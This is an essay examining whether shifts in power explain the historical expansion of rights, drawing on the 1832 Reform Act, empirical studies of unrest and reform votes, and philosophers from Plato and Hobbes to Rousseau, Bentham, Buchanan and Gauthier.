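# Whether the Distribution of Power Explains the Historical Expansion of Rights

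## What the claim says about rights, power and explanation

Over the past few centuries, many states have extended legal rights to people they once excluded, including serfs, slaves, wage labourers and women. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about why. Some argue that groups gained rights when they gained power, such as the ability to fight, withhold their labour or threaten revolt. Others argue that rights spread because enough people came to see the exclusion as wrong. The explanation based on power can mean several different things, as even a single case shows.

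In 1832, after riots, mass petitioning and a long fight with the House of Lords, the British Parliament gave the vote to men who occupied town property worth £10 a year and to several groups of tenants in the counties. The Reform Act also took away the seats of 56 boroughs and created 67 new constituencies, according to UK Parliament's *The Reform Act 1832*. *The 1832 Reform Act* (Salmon, 2025) reports that the electorate grew by about 314,000, from around 11 to 18 per cent of adult men, and that most working-class men still could not vote.

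Someone who says that power explains the 1832 Reform Act may mean that crowds frightened Parliament. The Lords threw out an earlier bill on 8 October 1831, by 199 votes to 158, and the timeline on The Peel Web, a history website, lists riots in Derby and Nottingham from that day and in Bristol three weeks later. Ball, Askew and colleagues put the deaths in the three cities in the scores. Or the speaker may mean that the landed class could not govern without the people it let in. Two days after the defeat, Earl Grey, the prime minister, told his colleague Palmerston that without the middle classes "the power of the gentry is nothing" (quoted on The Peel Web). The speaker might even mean Grey's own power, since the Tory lords gave way only when they heard of his plan to have the king create enough new peers to outvote them. A few people would instead mean that the £10 householders had a right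 to the vote because they had become strong enough to insist on it.

Grey's hold over the Lords shows that the claim becomes empty if it counts power in anyone's hands. Whenever a law passes, someone had the power to pass it, so power would explain every right that any parliament ever granted without explaining why one group gained a right and another did not. The version worth arguing about concerns how much the people who gained a right could hurt or help those who granted it.

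### Moral, legal and effective rights

A moral right is a justified claim on other people's conduct, whether or not any law or custom recognises it. A legal right is a claim that a state's law recognises. An effective right is a claim that its holder can get others to honour in practice.

The division between moral and legal rights is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* traces moral rights to moral reasons and legal rights to the laws of a society. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights relied on the same division. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Concept of Human Rights and the Global History of an Idea*, points out that they wrote of recognising human rights, not creating them, which makes sense only if the rights already existed. Some legal theorists doubt that they did, arguing that nobody can say clearly which moral rights there are until a statute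 or a court fixes their content. Mahlmann thinks this too pessimistic. The dispute matters less to a historical explanation than it might seem, because a historian can date a statute without settling whether it recognised an existing moral right.

The gap between legal and effective rights matters a great deal, as many examples from the years after 1832 show. To vote, a man with a £10 house had to have lived in or near the borough for six months, paid his local taxes on time and paid a shilling every year to register, according to Salmon (2026) in *Who could vote?*. Poor relief within the previous year disqualified him, and in some cases so could a free vaccination. In the counties voters declared their choice in public, and the sociologist D. C. Moore argued that the new tenant voters overwhelmingly voted with their landlords, willingly or otherwise. A tenant who did so for fear of losing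 his farm had a legal right to vote but hardly an effective one.

The word "right" also covers several different legal relations. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated four of them, and the one he took to be central is the claim-right. A has a claim-right that B do something if, and only if, B has a duty to A to do it. In Hohfeld's own example, which a Pomona College page quotes, X's right that Y stay off X's land is the same thing as Y's duty to X to stay off. The right to vote contains a claim-right of this kind, because the official at the poll has a duty to the qualified voter to take his vote. (Another of Hohfeld's four relations is called a "power". He meant a legal ability, such as the ability to make a will or a contract, and it has nothing to do with strength.)

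Hohfeld's analysis is useful here because it raises the question of who took on the duty. Explaining why the £10 householders gained the vote means explaining why men who had owed them nothing at elections accepted an obligation to them.

Not everyone agrees that every claim has a matching duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* reports a counterexample from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which the law may give children a right to part of a dead parent's estate before any court has appointed an executor, so for a time nobody has a duty to pay them. The example may well refute Hohfeld's equivalence as a matter of logic, but the equivalence can still be used for effective rights, because the children cannot get their money until an executor owes it to them.

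### Armed, economic and organisational power

For the causal question, power is the ability to harm others or to withhold benefits from them. Armed power is the ability to do this by violence, with muskets or with a crowd that can burn down a jail. Economic power rests on what others would lose if a group stopped working, lending, buying or paying taxes. Organisational power is the ability to act together, and it works mostly by letting a group use the other two. For example, a million labourers who resent their wages but are not organised can put very little pressure on anyone.

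Contemporaries in 1831 understood how one kind of power could turn into another. The political unions, the associations that ran the reform campaign, were organised but unarmed, and they held meetings and gathered signatures. In November 1831, according to The Peel Web's timeline, a proclamation appeared against organising the unions on military lines.

The definition of power deliberately excludes persuasion. A speech that changes a legislator's mind about justice does not make him worse off. If changing minds counted as power, explanations based on belief would also be explanations based on power, and there would be no difference between them to test.

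### Making a right valid and explaining who got it

The slogan that rights come from power can mean two things. The grounding claim is that having power makes a right valid. The causal claim is that shifts in power explain which groups obtained legal and effective rights, and when. Some philosophers have accepted the grounding claim, although it fits poorly with ordinary usage. The Keywords Project's *Rights*, a history of the word, describes an old legal sense in which a right gets its authority from being justifiable on grounds other than force.

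Either thesis can be true while the other is false. Suppose two neighbours in an English town in 1833 rent their houses for £10 and £9 a year, and only the one paying £10 can vote. If Parliament drew the line there because householders above it, taken together, had money and organisation that the gentry needed, and those below it did not, the causal claim holds for this case. But we can't infer from this whether the man paying £9 had a justified claim to be heard. Someone who believes he was wronged can accept the whole causal explanation and make it part of the complaint.

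Suppose instead that strength does make a right valid, and that the £10 householders had been strong for twenty years. Parliament ignored them throughout, then gave them the vote because a majority of its members became convinced, as a matter of conscience, that the old system was unjust. The grounding claim is then true by assumption, but the causal claim is false, because the householders' strength doesn't explain why or when they got the vote.

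Historical evidence bears directly only on the causal claim. Counting riots cannot show that a right is valid, and refuting the grounding claim would not affect the causal claim.

### Three ways in which rights expand

The causal claim must also specify what it explains, because "the expansion of rights" can refer to several changes that don't always occur together. More people may hold a right, a right may protect more of its holders' interests, or the people who owe the matching duty may become more likely to perform it.

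The Act of 1832, usually cited as an example of more people gaining a right, also excluded some people from voting. It limited the vote to "male persons" for the first time, though women had very occasionally voted before. It also removed many existing voters, chiefly people who lived outside their borough and certain classes of freeman. Salmon estimates that for every three new borough electors, at least one old elector lost his vote. In Maldon the number of electors fell from over 3,000 to 716. A theory that the strong gain rights has to explain why the Maldon freemen lost the vote as well as why the £10 householders gained it.

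A recent example shows more clearly how the interests that a right protects can grow. Mahlmann describes how public authorities' duty to protect people actively, not just leave them alone, has come to include protection against severe effects of climate change, while the holders of the right have stayed the same. The secret ballot of 1872 changed enforcement. It mattered to people who already had the vote, because a landlord could no longer watch how his tenant used it.

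Unlike the other two, enforcement needs continuous funding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a right against assault needs a legal system with a budget. A group might therefore be strong enough to win a statute but too weak to get it applied. If the causal claim is right, a group that loses power should also notice the loss first in how officials treat it, perhaps long before anyone repeals a law.

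### What would make the causal claim testable

It is easy to make the causal claim untestable by accident, by inferring a group's power from the rights it won. For example, someone might say that the £10 householders got the vote because they were powerful, then cite their getting the vote as evidence of their power. By the same reasoning, working men didn't get the vote because they were too weak. This reasoning fits any outcome. The only way to avoid the circularity is to measure a group's power before it wins the right, using evidence other than the win.

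In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, the economists Aidt and Franck study the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, when an early version of the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Because a threat of revolution cannot be observed directly, they instead use the number of people who took part in violent unrest in each county between January 1828 and the day of the vote. The figures come from a catalogue of protests that researchers had compiled from eight London periodicals. In a companion article, *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, they count the rural riots within ten kilometres of each constituency before the general election of 1831.

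These are real measurements, and they precede the outcome, but they are imperfect. A group that everyone fears may never need to riot, while another may riot often because it has no other option and troops can easily disperse it.

The timing has to fit too. The riots of October 1831 followed the Lords' vote of 8 October, so they cannot explain that vote, though they could help to explain why the Lords let a later bill through in 1832. Cases where power rose and no right followed also count against the claim, and they are easily left out. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2021) looks for such cases and, using newspaper mentions, finds no correlation between rioting and discussion of parliamentary reform over the eighty years before the crisis. A defender can reply that unrest produces reform only when a party willing to concede is in office. That may be true,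 but it makes the party in office part of the explanation.

Unrest and reform votes could go together without either causing the other if restless places had always sent reformers to Parliament. To test this, Aidt and Franck check whether the protests of 1828–31 "predict" how the members for the same places had voted on reform bills in 1810 and 1822. The protests do not predict those earlier votes, which is some reassurance that the later correlation is causal.

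None of this helps much if the rival explanations predict the same record. The main rivals are changed beliefs, competition between parties and the elite's own gain. Aidt and Franck partly separate the explanations by looking at individual members of Parliament. If members feared revolution, those from violent areas should have been more likely to vote for reform. If they responded to public opinion, support should have been higher where there were reform meetings and petitions. If they were looking after their own careers, they should have favoured the bill where their county stood to gain seats.

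Their answer gives weight to all three, but more to petitions and peaceful agitation than to violence. Whether that favours the causal claim depends on how petitions worked. A petition counts as persuasion if a member learned something about his constituents from it that changed his view of reform, and as power, in the sense defined above, if it reminded him that organised people could make his life difficult. Many petitions presumably did both, and counting them cannot separate the two effects. Evidence for changed beliefs would be clearer in cases where the people who gained a right could neither hurt nor help those who granted it. Evidence for party competition would be a party enfranchising its own likely supporters when there was little unrest.

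What happens after a reform can also help distinguish between explanations for it. Cox and colleagues reason that if Parliament had conceded the vote to calm a revolutionary threat, it should have needed to spend less on repression afterwards. Spending on police instead rose sharply, which they take as support for their own view that the reformers chiefly wanted to limit the Crown and the great patrons. This seems to us weaker evidence than they suggest, since a frightened government might well extend the vote and strengthen the police at the same time.

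Finally, even a fair test may not identify a single decisive cause. The bill had a majority of one, so two more votes against would have defeated it. Aidt and Franck estimate that urban unrest, peaceful campaigning for reform and political self-interest were each strong enough to have changed at least two votes. On those estimates, the bill would have failed if either the unrest or the peaceful campaign had been absent.

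## Whether power can make a right valid

Discussions of the grounding claim, that power makes a right valid, usually cite the same few authors, from Plato to Nietzsche. Fewer of these authors held that view than the slogan "might makes right" suggests. Some were describing how strong people behave, and Thomas Hobbes applied his version of the claim only to God.

### What the classical texts assert

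In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is "nothing other than the advantage of the stronger". The poor majority in a democracy, the rich in an oligarchy and the tyrant in a tyranny, he explains, each make laws that suit themselves, then call it just to obey them. Although this resembles the grounding claim, he later calls the tyrant who plunders his subjects perfectly unjust, and admires him for it. If strength made conduct just, the tyrant would be just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* therefore treats him as a debunker who thinks that talk of justice helps rulers control their subjects and that just people are dupes. That view is about who benefits from moral language, and it could be true even if nobody's rights were valid.

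Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, tries to justify the rule of the strong. He thinks the weak majority invented ordinary justice to hold down exceptional men. He looks for natural justice where human conventions have no hold, among animals and in relations between states. Because the strong dominate the weak there, he concludes that it is naturally just for them to do so. His examples include the Persian invasions of Greece and Scythia. *Callicles' speech on Nature and Justice in Plato's Gorgias* also includes the example of Heracles, who drove off Geryon's cattle on the principle that the possessions of the weaker belong to the stronger.

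A modern reader will probably object that the behaviour of animals doesn't show how anyone ought to behave. Socrates makes a different objection. The many are evidently strong enough to impose their laws on the gifted few, so by Callicles' own standard those laws are naturally just. Callicles answers that by "superior" he means intelligent and brave. This rescues his aristocrats but gives up the grounding claim, because intelligent and brave men can lose. (Both of the Persian invasions he admires failed.)

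The Athenian envoys at Melos, in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, are the most famous speakers on the subject, and they claim no right at all. They decline to argue that Athens earned its empire by defeating Persia. They tell the Melians that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". The Melians then have to argue that sparing them would serve Athens's interests.

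Friedrich Nietzsche similarly defines my rights, in section 112 of *Daybreak* (1881), as the part of my power that others both concede to me and want me to keep. They may want this because they expect the same protection in return, because fighting me looks dangerous, or because they may need me as an ally. They may also have power to spare and give some of it away. If my power collapses, they stop recognising my rights, and if it grows a great deal, I stop recognising theirs. In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche later described the passage as an account of how justice began as a settlement between roughly equal powers.

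All of this concerns which rights people recognise, and why. It is an early statement of the causal claim, and it includes an exception that is easy to forget, since a gift from people with power to spare can go to someone who could never have demanded it. Himmelmann (2017) describes a more radical side of Nietzsche's thought. If every effective force is a form of the will to power, then the belief that right and justice rest on something independent of power is an ideology that hides the facts. Even this would not make power the ground of valid rights, because it leaves no valid rights to be grounded. (Whether the history of rights gives any support to that conclusion is a separate question.)

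Hobbes comes closer to the grounding claim. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that God has the right to rule and afflict human beings because of his "irresistible power" and not because he created them. By nature, Hobbes argues, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. No human being was strong enough to enforce that right, so for their own safety people gave it up and set up a sovereign by common consent. Someone with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, so God still has it. Hobbes's example is Job, whose friends inferred from his suffering that he had sinned. God rejects their reasoning and justifies the suffering by his own power, asking Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

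On the most natural reading, God's power explains why he never gave up a right that everyone once had, rather than creating that right. Hobbes also writes that dominion belongs to the irresistible "by their excellence of power", which is closer to grounding the right in power. Either way, the original right to everything is only a liberty, the absence of any duty to hold back. It is not a claim-right in Hohfeld's sense, because where everyone may do anything, nobody has a duty to make way for anyone else. Since no human being is irresistible, the argument cannot justify any human ruler, and Hobbes instead bases the authority of kings on agreement.

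Baruch Spinoza removed that restriction. In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he holds that every individual thing has a right to do whatever it can. Big fish eat little fish by natural right, and a fool has as much right to follow his desires as a wise man has to follow reason. Natural right forbids only what nobody wants to do and nobody can do.

Spinoza's argument starts from God, who has a right over all things. The power of nature is God's power, so nature has a right to do everything it can. The power of nature is nothing but the power of all individual things together, and Spinoza concludes that each of them has a right to do everything it can. Grey, in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*, notes that commentators generally accept this argument as valid once they add the doctrines of Spinoza's *Ethics*. He argues that it is invalid because what is true of a whole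 need not be true of its parts. If a bicycle weighs less than twenty pounds, so does each of its parts, but many properties don't carry over in this way. For example, Spinoza himself held that God's essence and existence are identical but denied this of human beings. Grey also argues that the word "nature" changes meaning midway, from a single active substance to the collection of finite things.

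Spinoza's later, unfinished *Political Treatise* contains a version of the argument that Grey thinks avoids both mistakes, because it treats each thing's power as a direct expression of God's power. But this version still assumes that God's right is nothing but God's power. Anyone who doubts that power amounts to right among human beings has the same reason to doubt it in God's case, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

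### A better argument for the grounding claim

A defender can do better than Callicles or Spinoza's theology by starting from what a right requires of other people:

1. A has a right against B only if B has a duty to A.
2. B has a duty to A only if B has a reason to do what the duty requires.
3. Only power reliably gives B such a reason.
4. So A has a right against B only if there is power behind A's claim.

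Spinoza provides the best support for the premise about power. He thinks it is a law of human nature that people accept a loss only to gain something better or avoid something worse. He concludes that nobody can rely on a promise unless breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Someone who promises his goods to a robber under threat may therefore cheat the robber if he can. Similarly, someone who sincerely vows to fast for twenty days may break the vow if he finds that keeping it would do him serious harm.

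The link between rights and duties is the most secure part of the argument. It follows Hohfeld, who held that one person's claim against another is equivalent to the other's duty to that person. MacCormick's case of the estate without an executor, in which an heir has a right before anyone has the matching duty, only slightly weakens the link, because the rights that serfs, slaves and women lacked were mostly claims on how other people should treat them.

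The trouble is that the word "reason" has two senses. Suppose a landlord holds a deposit from a tenant who has moved abroad, and the sum is too small for her to sue over. He doesn't care about her, and nothing will happen to him if he keeps it. He has no reason to return the money in the sense that nothing moves him to, but he plainly has one in the sense that he took it on condition that he would give it back.

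If "reason" means a motive, not every duty needs one. If every duty did, the landlord would owe nothing because he doesn't care, and anyone could cancel a duty by becoming callous. If "reason" means a justification, it is hard to deny that every duty needs one, but Spinoza's observations no longer help, because they concern what moves people and don't show that only power can justify an act. The argument works only if "reason" means the same thing throughout, and neither meaning makes both premises plausible.

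A defender could reply that justifications do depend on motives. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something he already cares about. On his view, the callous landlord may have no reason to return the deposit. Philosophers still disagree about whether Williams was right, but even if he was, the premise about power does not follow. On his view, a landlord who would be ashamed to keep the deposit has a reason to return it even if the tenant has no power.

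To exclude shame and fairness as motives, the defender has to say that people act only from hope of gain or fear of loss. Spinoza comes close to saying this, but he also writes that if everyone were easily led by reason, they would keep their agreements faithfully because they wanted to preserve the state. He thinks threats are necessary because most people are not easily led by reason. So on his account, threats make people keep agreements they already had good reason to keep.

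The people who make the threats must also cooperate with one another. Socrates points out to Thrasymachus that even a gang of thieves can function only if its members treat one another justly. An army or a police force likewise depends on people who keep their commitments to each other when nobody is forcing them to. If only power could secure compliance, it is hard to see how anyone could assemble enough of it to threaten a whole population.

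The premise about power is much more plausible as a claim about effective rights. Tenants who can sue probably get their deposits back more often than tenants who can't, because a threat is often more dependable than a landlord's conscience. But this only shows which claims people honour, while the grounding claim was about which claims are justified.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be weaker than the slogan. It does not specify whose power must back the claim. If a court's power counts, then an orphan under the court's protection has as good a right as a duke with his own soldiers, and the argument gives no advantage to the strong. The conclusion also makes power only a necessary condition for a valid right. To show that power makes a right valid, the defender must add that when someone's power gives you a reason to comply, it also gives you a duty to comply.

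### Rousseau's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacks that extra step in *The Social Contract* (1762). He first explains why rulers find the idea attractive. Even the strongest man is never strong enough to stay master forever, so he needs his subjects to believe they have a duty to obey him. But force is a physical power, Rousseau argues, and he cannot see what moral effect it could have. Yielding to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, not a duty.

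He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that force does create right. In that case, whoever overcomes the strongest man inherits his right. People may legitimately disobey as soon as they can get away with it, so all that matters is to become the strongest. While the force lasts, people obey because they must, and when it ends, the right and any duty to obey end with it. He concludes that the word "right" adds nothing to "force".

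Rousseau applies the same reasoning to the religious instruction to obey the powers that be. If it means "yield to force", he says, it is good advice but unnecessary, since nobody ever fails to follow it. If the argument is that all power comes from God, he replies that all sickness does too, and people may still call a doctor. He adds that a robber with a pistol can force his victim to hand over a purse, but suggests that the victim would have no duty in conscience to give it up if he could hide it, even though the pistol is also a power.

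Spinoza, who died in 1677, had already accepted most of these consequences. He writes that a sovereign keeps the right to command only while he can enforce it, and he agrees that the victim may cheat the robber. So Rousseau's objection shows that Spinoza uses the word "right" for something else, not that he contradicts himself. Ordinarily, we say that someone has a right partly so that we can say when someone else has violated it. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's cow and she cannot stop him. If her right extends only as far as her power, she had no right to keep the cow, so he violated nothing. On this view nobody can violate a natural right, because succeeding in the attempt proves that the victim didn't have it.

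The best answer is to count lasting power and ignore the outcome of a single encounter. The woman with the cow may usually be able to call on her relatives or a magistrate, in which case she had a right and the thief violated it, even though he escaped. This is an improvement, and it deals with ordinary crime. It does not help people who have no such power to begin with, such as a slave whose master has the law, the militia and the neighbours on his side. The defender has to say that the master does not wrong the slave. (Contract theories, which treat rights as terms that it would pay each party to accept, give prudence a larger role than Rousseau does, though they require an agreement as well as force.)

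### People who cannot enforce their rights

Status-based views start from people in the slave's position and hold that a being has moral rights because of what it is, such as a person or a sentient creature, and not because of what it can do to others. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, takes this position in its preamble, which grounds freedom and justice in the inherent dignity and equal rights of all members of the human family. The preamble also refers to the barbarous acts of the years just past. The German government had stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935 and went on to murder millions of people who had almost no means of resisting it. If power made rights valid, those people would have had no rights for the government to violate.

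The preamble also contains an argument from force. It says that the law should protect human rights so that people are not driven, as a last resort, to rebel. It treats the danger of rebellion as a reason for governments to protect the rights, without making the rights depend on anyone's ability to rebel.

A declaration can assert that people have inherent dignity without showing that they do. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove that anyone who acts must accept that people have rights. Anyone who acts regards the purpose of the action as worth pursuing. Nobody can pursue purposes without freedom and some basic well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary. Gewirth infers that every agent must claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to take them away. The only ground for this claim is being an agent with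 purposes, so consistency requires granting the same right to every other agent.

This argument does not refer to strength, but many philosophers doubt one of its steps. My need for freedom gives me an excellent reason to defend it, but it does not obviously follow that you have a reason not to interfere with it. A strong man who says "I need my freedom and will fight for it" does not seem to contradict himself if he ignores mine.

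James Griffin did not attempt a proof of that kind. In *On Human Rights* (2008), he argued that human rights protect normative agency, the capacity to form an idea of a worthwhile life and to pursue it. He relied on the great value that people already place on living such a life. Infants and people with advanced dementia lack this capacity, and Griffin accepted that they do not have human rights, although others owe them a great deal. The Universal Declaration makes no such exception. Someone who wants to include infants can base rights on sentience instead, but must then explain why most animals don't have the same rights.

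Agency is different from power, because a person can have agency with almost no power. A prisoner in solitary confinement, for example, can still think about how he wants to live, even though he can't harm or help anyone.

The case against the grounding claim does not depend on Gewirth or Griffin being right about the details. A farmer with ten armed brothers hardly needs a right to his field, since his neighbours will leave it alone anyway, but a widow with no relatives needs one because she may have nothing else to appeal to. The grounding claim implies that the farmer has the right and the widow does not, which gets the purpose of rights backwards. This would not persuade Callicles, and perhaps no argument from premises he shares would. But someone who tells the widow that she has no complaint needs premises more certain than the belief that she has one, and an argument that uses "reason"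 in two different senses does not provide them.

### Bentham's criticism and what it concedes

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, would have told the widow that she has a right only if the law gives her one. In *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, an extract from a work published after his death, he attacks the French revolutionaries' declaration that every political association exists to preserve natural rights. He argues that there are no rights without laws, and no laws without government. People who lack rights suffer for it and so have a reason to want them, but that reason is not itself a right, just as "hunger is not bread". He calls natural rights nonsense, and he calls imprescriptible rights, which no government may ever cancel, "nonsense upon stilts".

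Bentham also worried that if the people may rise up whenever a government violates a right, and nobody can say exactly what the rights are, no government is safe, including the one that made the declaration. He wanted people to specify each right and ask whether keeping it would do more good than abolishing it. His complaint about vague declarations is fair, but a vague claim can still be valid, and later treaties and courts have defined many human rights in some detail.

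Bentham did not hold the grounding claim either, although he thought that force had created almost every government. He argues that governors have a moral duty to make people as happy as they can, wherever they rule and however their governments were formed. He also writes that it is wrong to abolish a right while it benefits society. So he accepts that some claims deserve legal protection before they have it, and that a government can act wrongly by withholding it. His standard is happiness, regardless of how strong the people concerned are. What he calls a reason for wishing there were a right is often what other writers call a moral right.

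Later critics have made similar concessions. Raymond Geuss, in *History and Illusion in Politics* (2001), argues that if no mechanism enforces human rights, calling them rights only means that it would be morally good if someone enforced them. His argument leaves the moral judgement in place. The legal positivist H. L. A. Hart held that a legal system exists only where people generally obey it, which gives power an important part in sustaining legal rights. Yet in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he distinguished obligation from mere compulsion, much as Rousseau had. In his example, a bank clerk threatened by a gunman is obliged to hand over money but has no obligation to do so.

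Bentham and the defenders of status-based rights still disagree in substance. Bentham says that society should abolish any right whose abolition would be to its advantage. If taking the widow's field benefited everyone else more than it harmed her, he would have no objection in principle to a law that took it. Gewirth and Griffin would say that she may still have a claim against such a law, and that the gain to others does not automatically defeat it. None of the three would settle the matter by asking whether she had the power to defend the field.

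## Rights as the terms of a bargain between unequals

Some contract theories give strength a place in morality without holding that force makes anything right. These theories treat rights as rules that self-interested people accept because each expects to do better with them than without them. Two farmers who agree to stop raiding each other's barns both gain, even if neither cares what happens to the other. Their agreement gives each a right to his own grain, but their strength affects what they agree to.

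According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contract theory has to describe the situation before the agreement and the people who make it, particularly their motives. If they are self-interested, whoever has less to lose from failing to agree can hold out for better terms. A theory of this kind gives the causal claim a mechanism by explaining why a strong group would grant rights to a weaker one at all, and why the terms might change as their relative strength changes.

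### Rough equality and Hume's weak creatures

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks the differences are too small for anyone to claim a benefit that the rest could not claim as well. The peace has to include everyone because anyone can be dangerous. In chapter 15 he adds that even if nature made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should concede them equality anyway.

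Hobbes was describing people without a government, but most of the groups that later sought rights already lived under one. A field hand might be able to kill a sleeping planter, but that gives him very little to bargain with if patrols break up meetings, informers earn rewards and a militia stands ready to take revenge.

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would bother to divide it into property, and after a shipwreck it is no crime to seize whatever might save you. Hume then imagined a species living among us, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He concluded that the laws of humanity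 would bind us to give such creatures "gentle usage", but only out of compassion and kindness. We would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take.

In Hohfeld's terms, we would have duties concerning these creatures, but they would have no claim-rights against us. In practice, we would owe them only kindness and would decide ourselves what that required.

Hume thought that human beings plainly stand in this relation to animals, though he left it to others to decide how far animals can reason. His next two examples fit his theory less well. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over Native Americans, whom he calls "barbarous Indians", "tempted us to imagine" that the relation was the same, and made Europeans throw off justice and even humanity. This reads as a criticism, since he thinks we owe humanity to the weak. The example also suggests that people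 who want someone's land are poor judges of whether the owner is too weak to have rights.

Hume adds that in many nations men reduce women to a similar slavery and let them own nothing. Men acting together have enough bodily force to keep up this "severe tyranny" in every country, but he thinks women can usually break up the alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and share the rights of society. This account is far too optimistic, since English common law in Hume's lifetime gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. It is still a claim about power, because he thinks women gain rights by dividing the men who could otherwise hold them down. Charm is bargaining power if it works because men fear losing women's company, but it is persuasion if it changes what men think women deserve.

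Hume also described how justice spreads. A family adopts rules because its members cannot live together without them. Several families form a society and extend the rules to its borders, and societies that find it useful to deal with one another extend them further. He believed history confirmed that justice had spread gradually in this way. In his explanation, justice can spread without a revolt or a change of heart, but the explanation gives no reason to expect it to keep spreading once societies have nothing more to gain.

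### James Buchanan's disarmament and Gauthier's proviso

The American economist James Buchanan tried to work out what unequal people would agree to if nobody had any rights to begin with. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) starts with two people and one scarce good, which they happen to receive in some proportion. Each can raid the other's stock and guard his own, and each puts effort into this until any further effort would not be worth the gain. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution". Each person now knows roughly what he can expect to keep, though the amounts may be very unequal. This is not a system of rights, because nobody has agreed to anything.

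Both people can then see that they are wasting effort on raids and guards. If they disarm and accept limits on what each may take, both gain, and those limits are the first property rights. In Buchanan's example, the stronger person gets 9 and the weaker 2 in anarchy, while they get 19 and 7 if both respect the agreement, so the weaker person gains but remains far behind. Either would do better still by cheating while the other kept the agreement (the stronger would get 22, or the weaker 11), so they need a state to enforce it. The economics website Econlib lists four elements in Buchanan's full contract: disarmament, a definition of rights, limits on the state that protects them, and rules for deciding collectively what else the state should provide.

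Buchanan reasoned that if the weaker person lives better by stealing than he could by working for himself, he will not agree to respect property until the stronger one hands over some goods. A transfer to the poor can therefore be part of the bargain even if nobody cares about fairness. If the differences in strength are very large, the contract may instead resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in exchange for slightly more than they could secure in anarchy. Buchanan wanted a framework general enough to cover slavery, though he was not recommending it. But the framework provides no objection to such terms, because its only test is whether each party prefers them to the natural distribution.

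The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thought that people would not willingly keep an agreement that began with force (*Morals by Agreement*, 1986, reprinted in part in Farrelly's 2004 anthology *Contemporary Political Theory*). Like Buchanan, he starts from self-interest. He argues that people who are disposed to keep fair agreements with others who will do the same get more opportunities to cooperate, and that these opportunities are worth more than what they lose when someone cheats them. But someone who seizes another person's product and then proposes a deal can expect only grudging acceptance. Gauthier therefore adds a proviso that nobody may improve his own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, so nobody should enter the bargain worse off than if the two parties had never met.

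Gauthier's proviso would exclude the slave contract if it applied, but he limits it to people who can hope to gain from cooperating with one another. He concedes that a much stronger party may benefit most from coercing the other, and his theory then gives it no reason to refrain. The proviso therefore seems to protect a slave only if the master would gain more from willing cooperation than from forced labour.

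### How much each side can demand

Some simple arithmetic shows what each side's position is worth. Suppose A owns land, B is a labourer, and together they can produce 100 bushels of grain. The disagreement point is what each would get without a deal, and the surplus is what remains of the 100 after subtracting both amounts. If the two are equally good at bargaining, it is natural to assume that they split the surplus evenly:

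Each party's share = its own disagreement payoff + ½ × (100 − A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

The mathematician John Nash derived this division in 1950 from a few general conditions, for cases where, as here, the parties can divide the product in any proportion and value every bushel equally. Gauthier's own principle, which makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible, gives the same answer here. Each party could hope for at most the whole surplus and gives up half of it.

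B gets nothing without an agreement in any of these cases:

| What A can do without B | A's disagreement payoff | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Produce 90 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| Produce 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Produce 100, but B can destroy 60 at no cost to himself | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

If A buys a machine that raises what he can produce alone from 40 bushels to 90, B's share falls from 30 to 5, although B works as hard as before and the joint harvest is still 100. Once A can produce all 100 alone, B gets nothing. But if B can then burn 60 bushels, he gets 30 again. The threat earns B the same share that his labor originally did, because in both cases A would have only 40 bushels if they failed to agree.

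A has the same incentive to remove either kind of power B holds. He would pay up to 30 bushels for a machine that makes B unnecessary or for a fence that makes B harmless. If a group gets its rights through a bargain like this, the other side has a continuing reason to weaken that group.

Gauthier's proviso denies the arsonist a share but lets the labourer keep his 30. In the arsonist's case, A can produce 100 alone and would have all of it if A and B had never met. In the labourer's case, A needs B's work, and B's refusal to work would leave A no worse off than if they had never met.

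The proviso can also restrain the stronger party. Suppose A could grow 40 bushels alone and B could grow 20, and cooperation would add 40 more, which they would split equally. B would end up with 40 bushels. But if A can first seize B's 20 bushels without losing any of its own, A starts from 60 and B from nothing, and B ends up with only 20. Gauthier would insist on the first division, while Buchanan's framework allows the second because it starts from whatever each side can hold by force.

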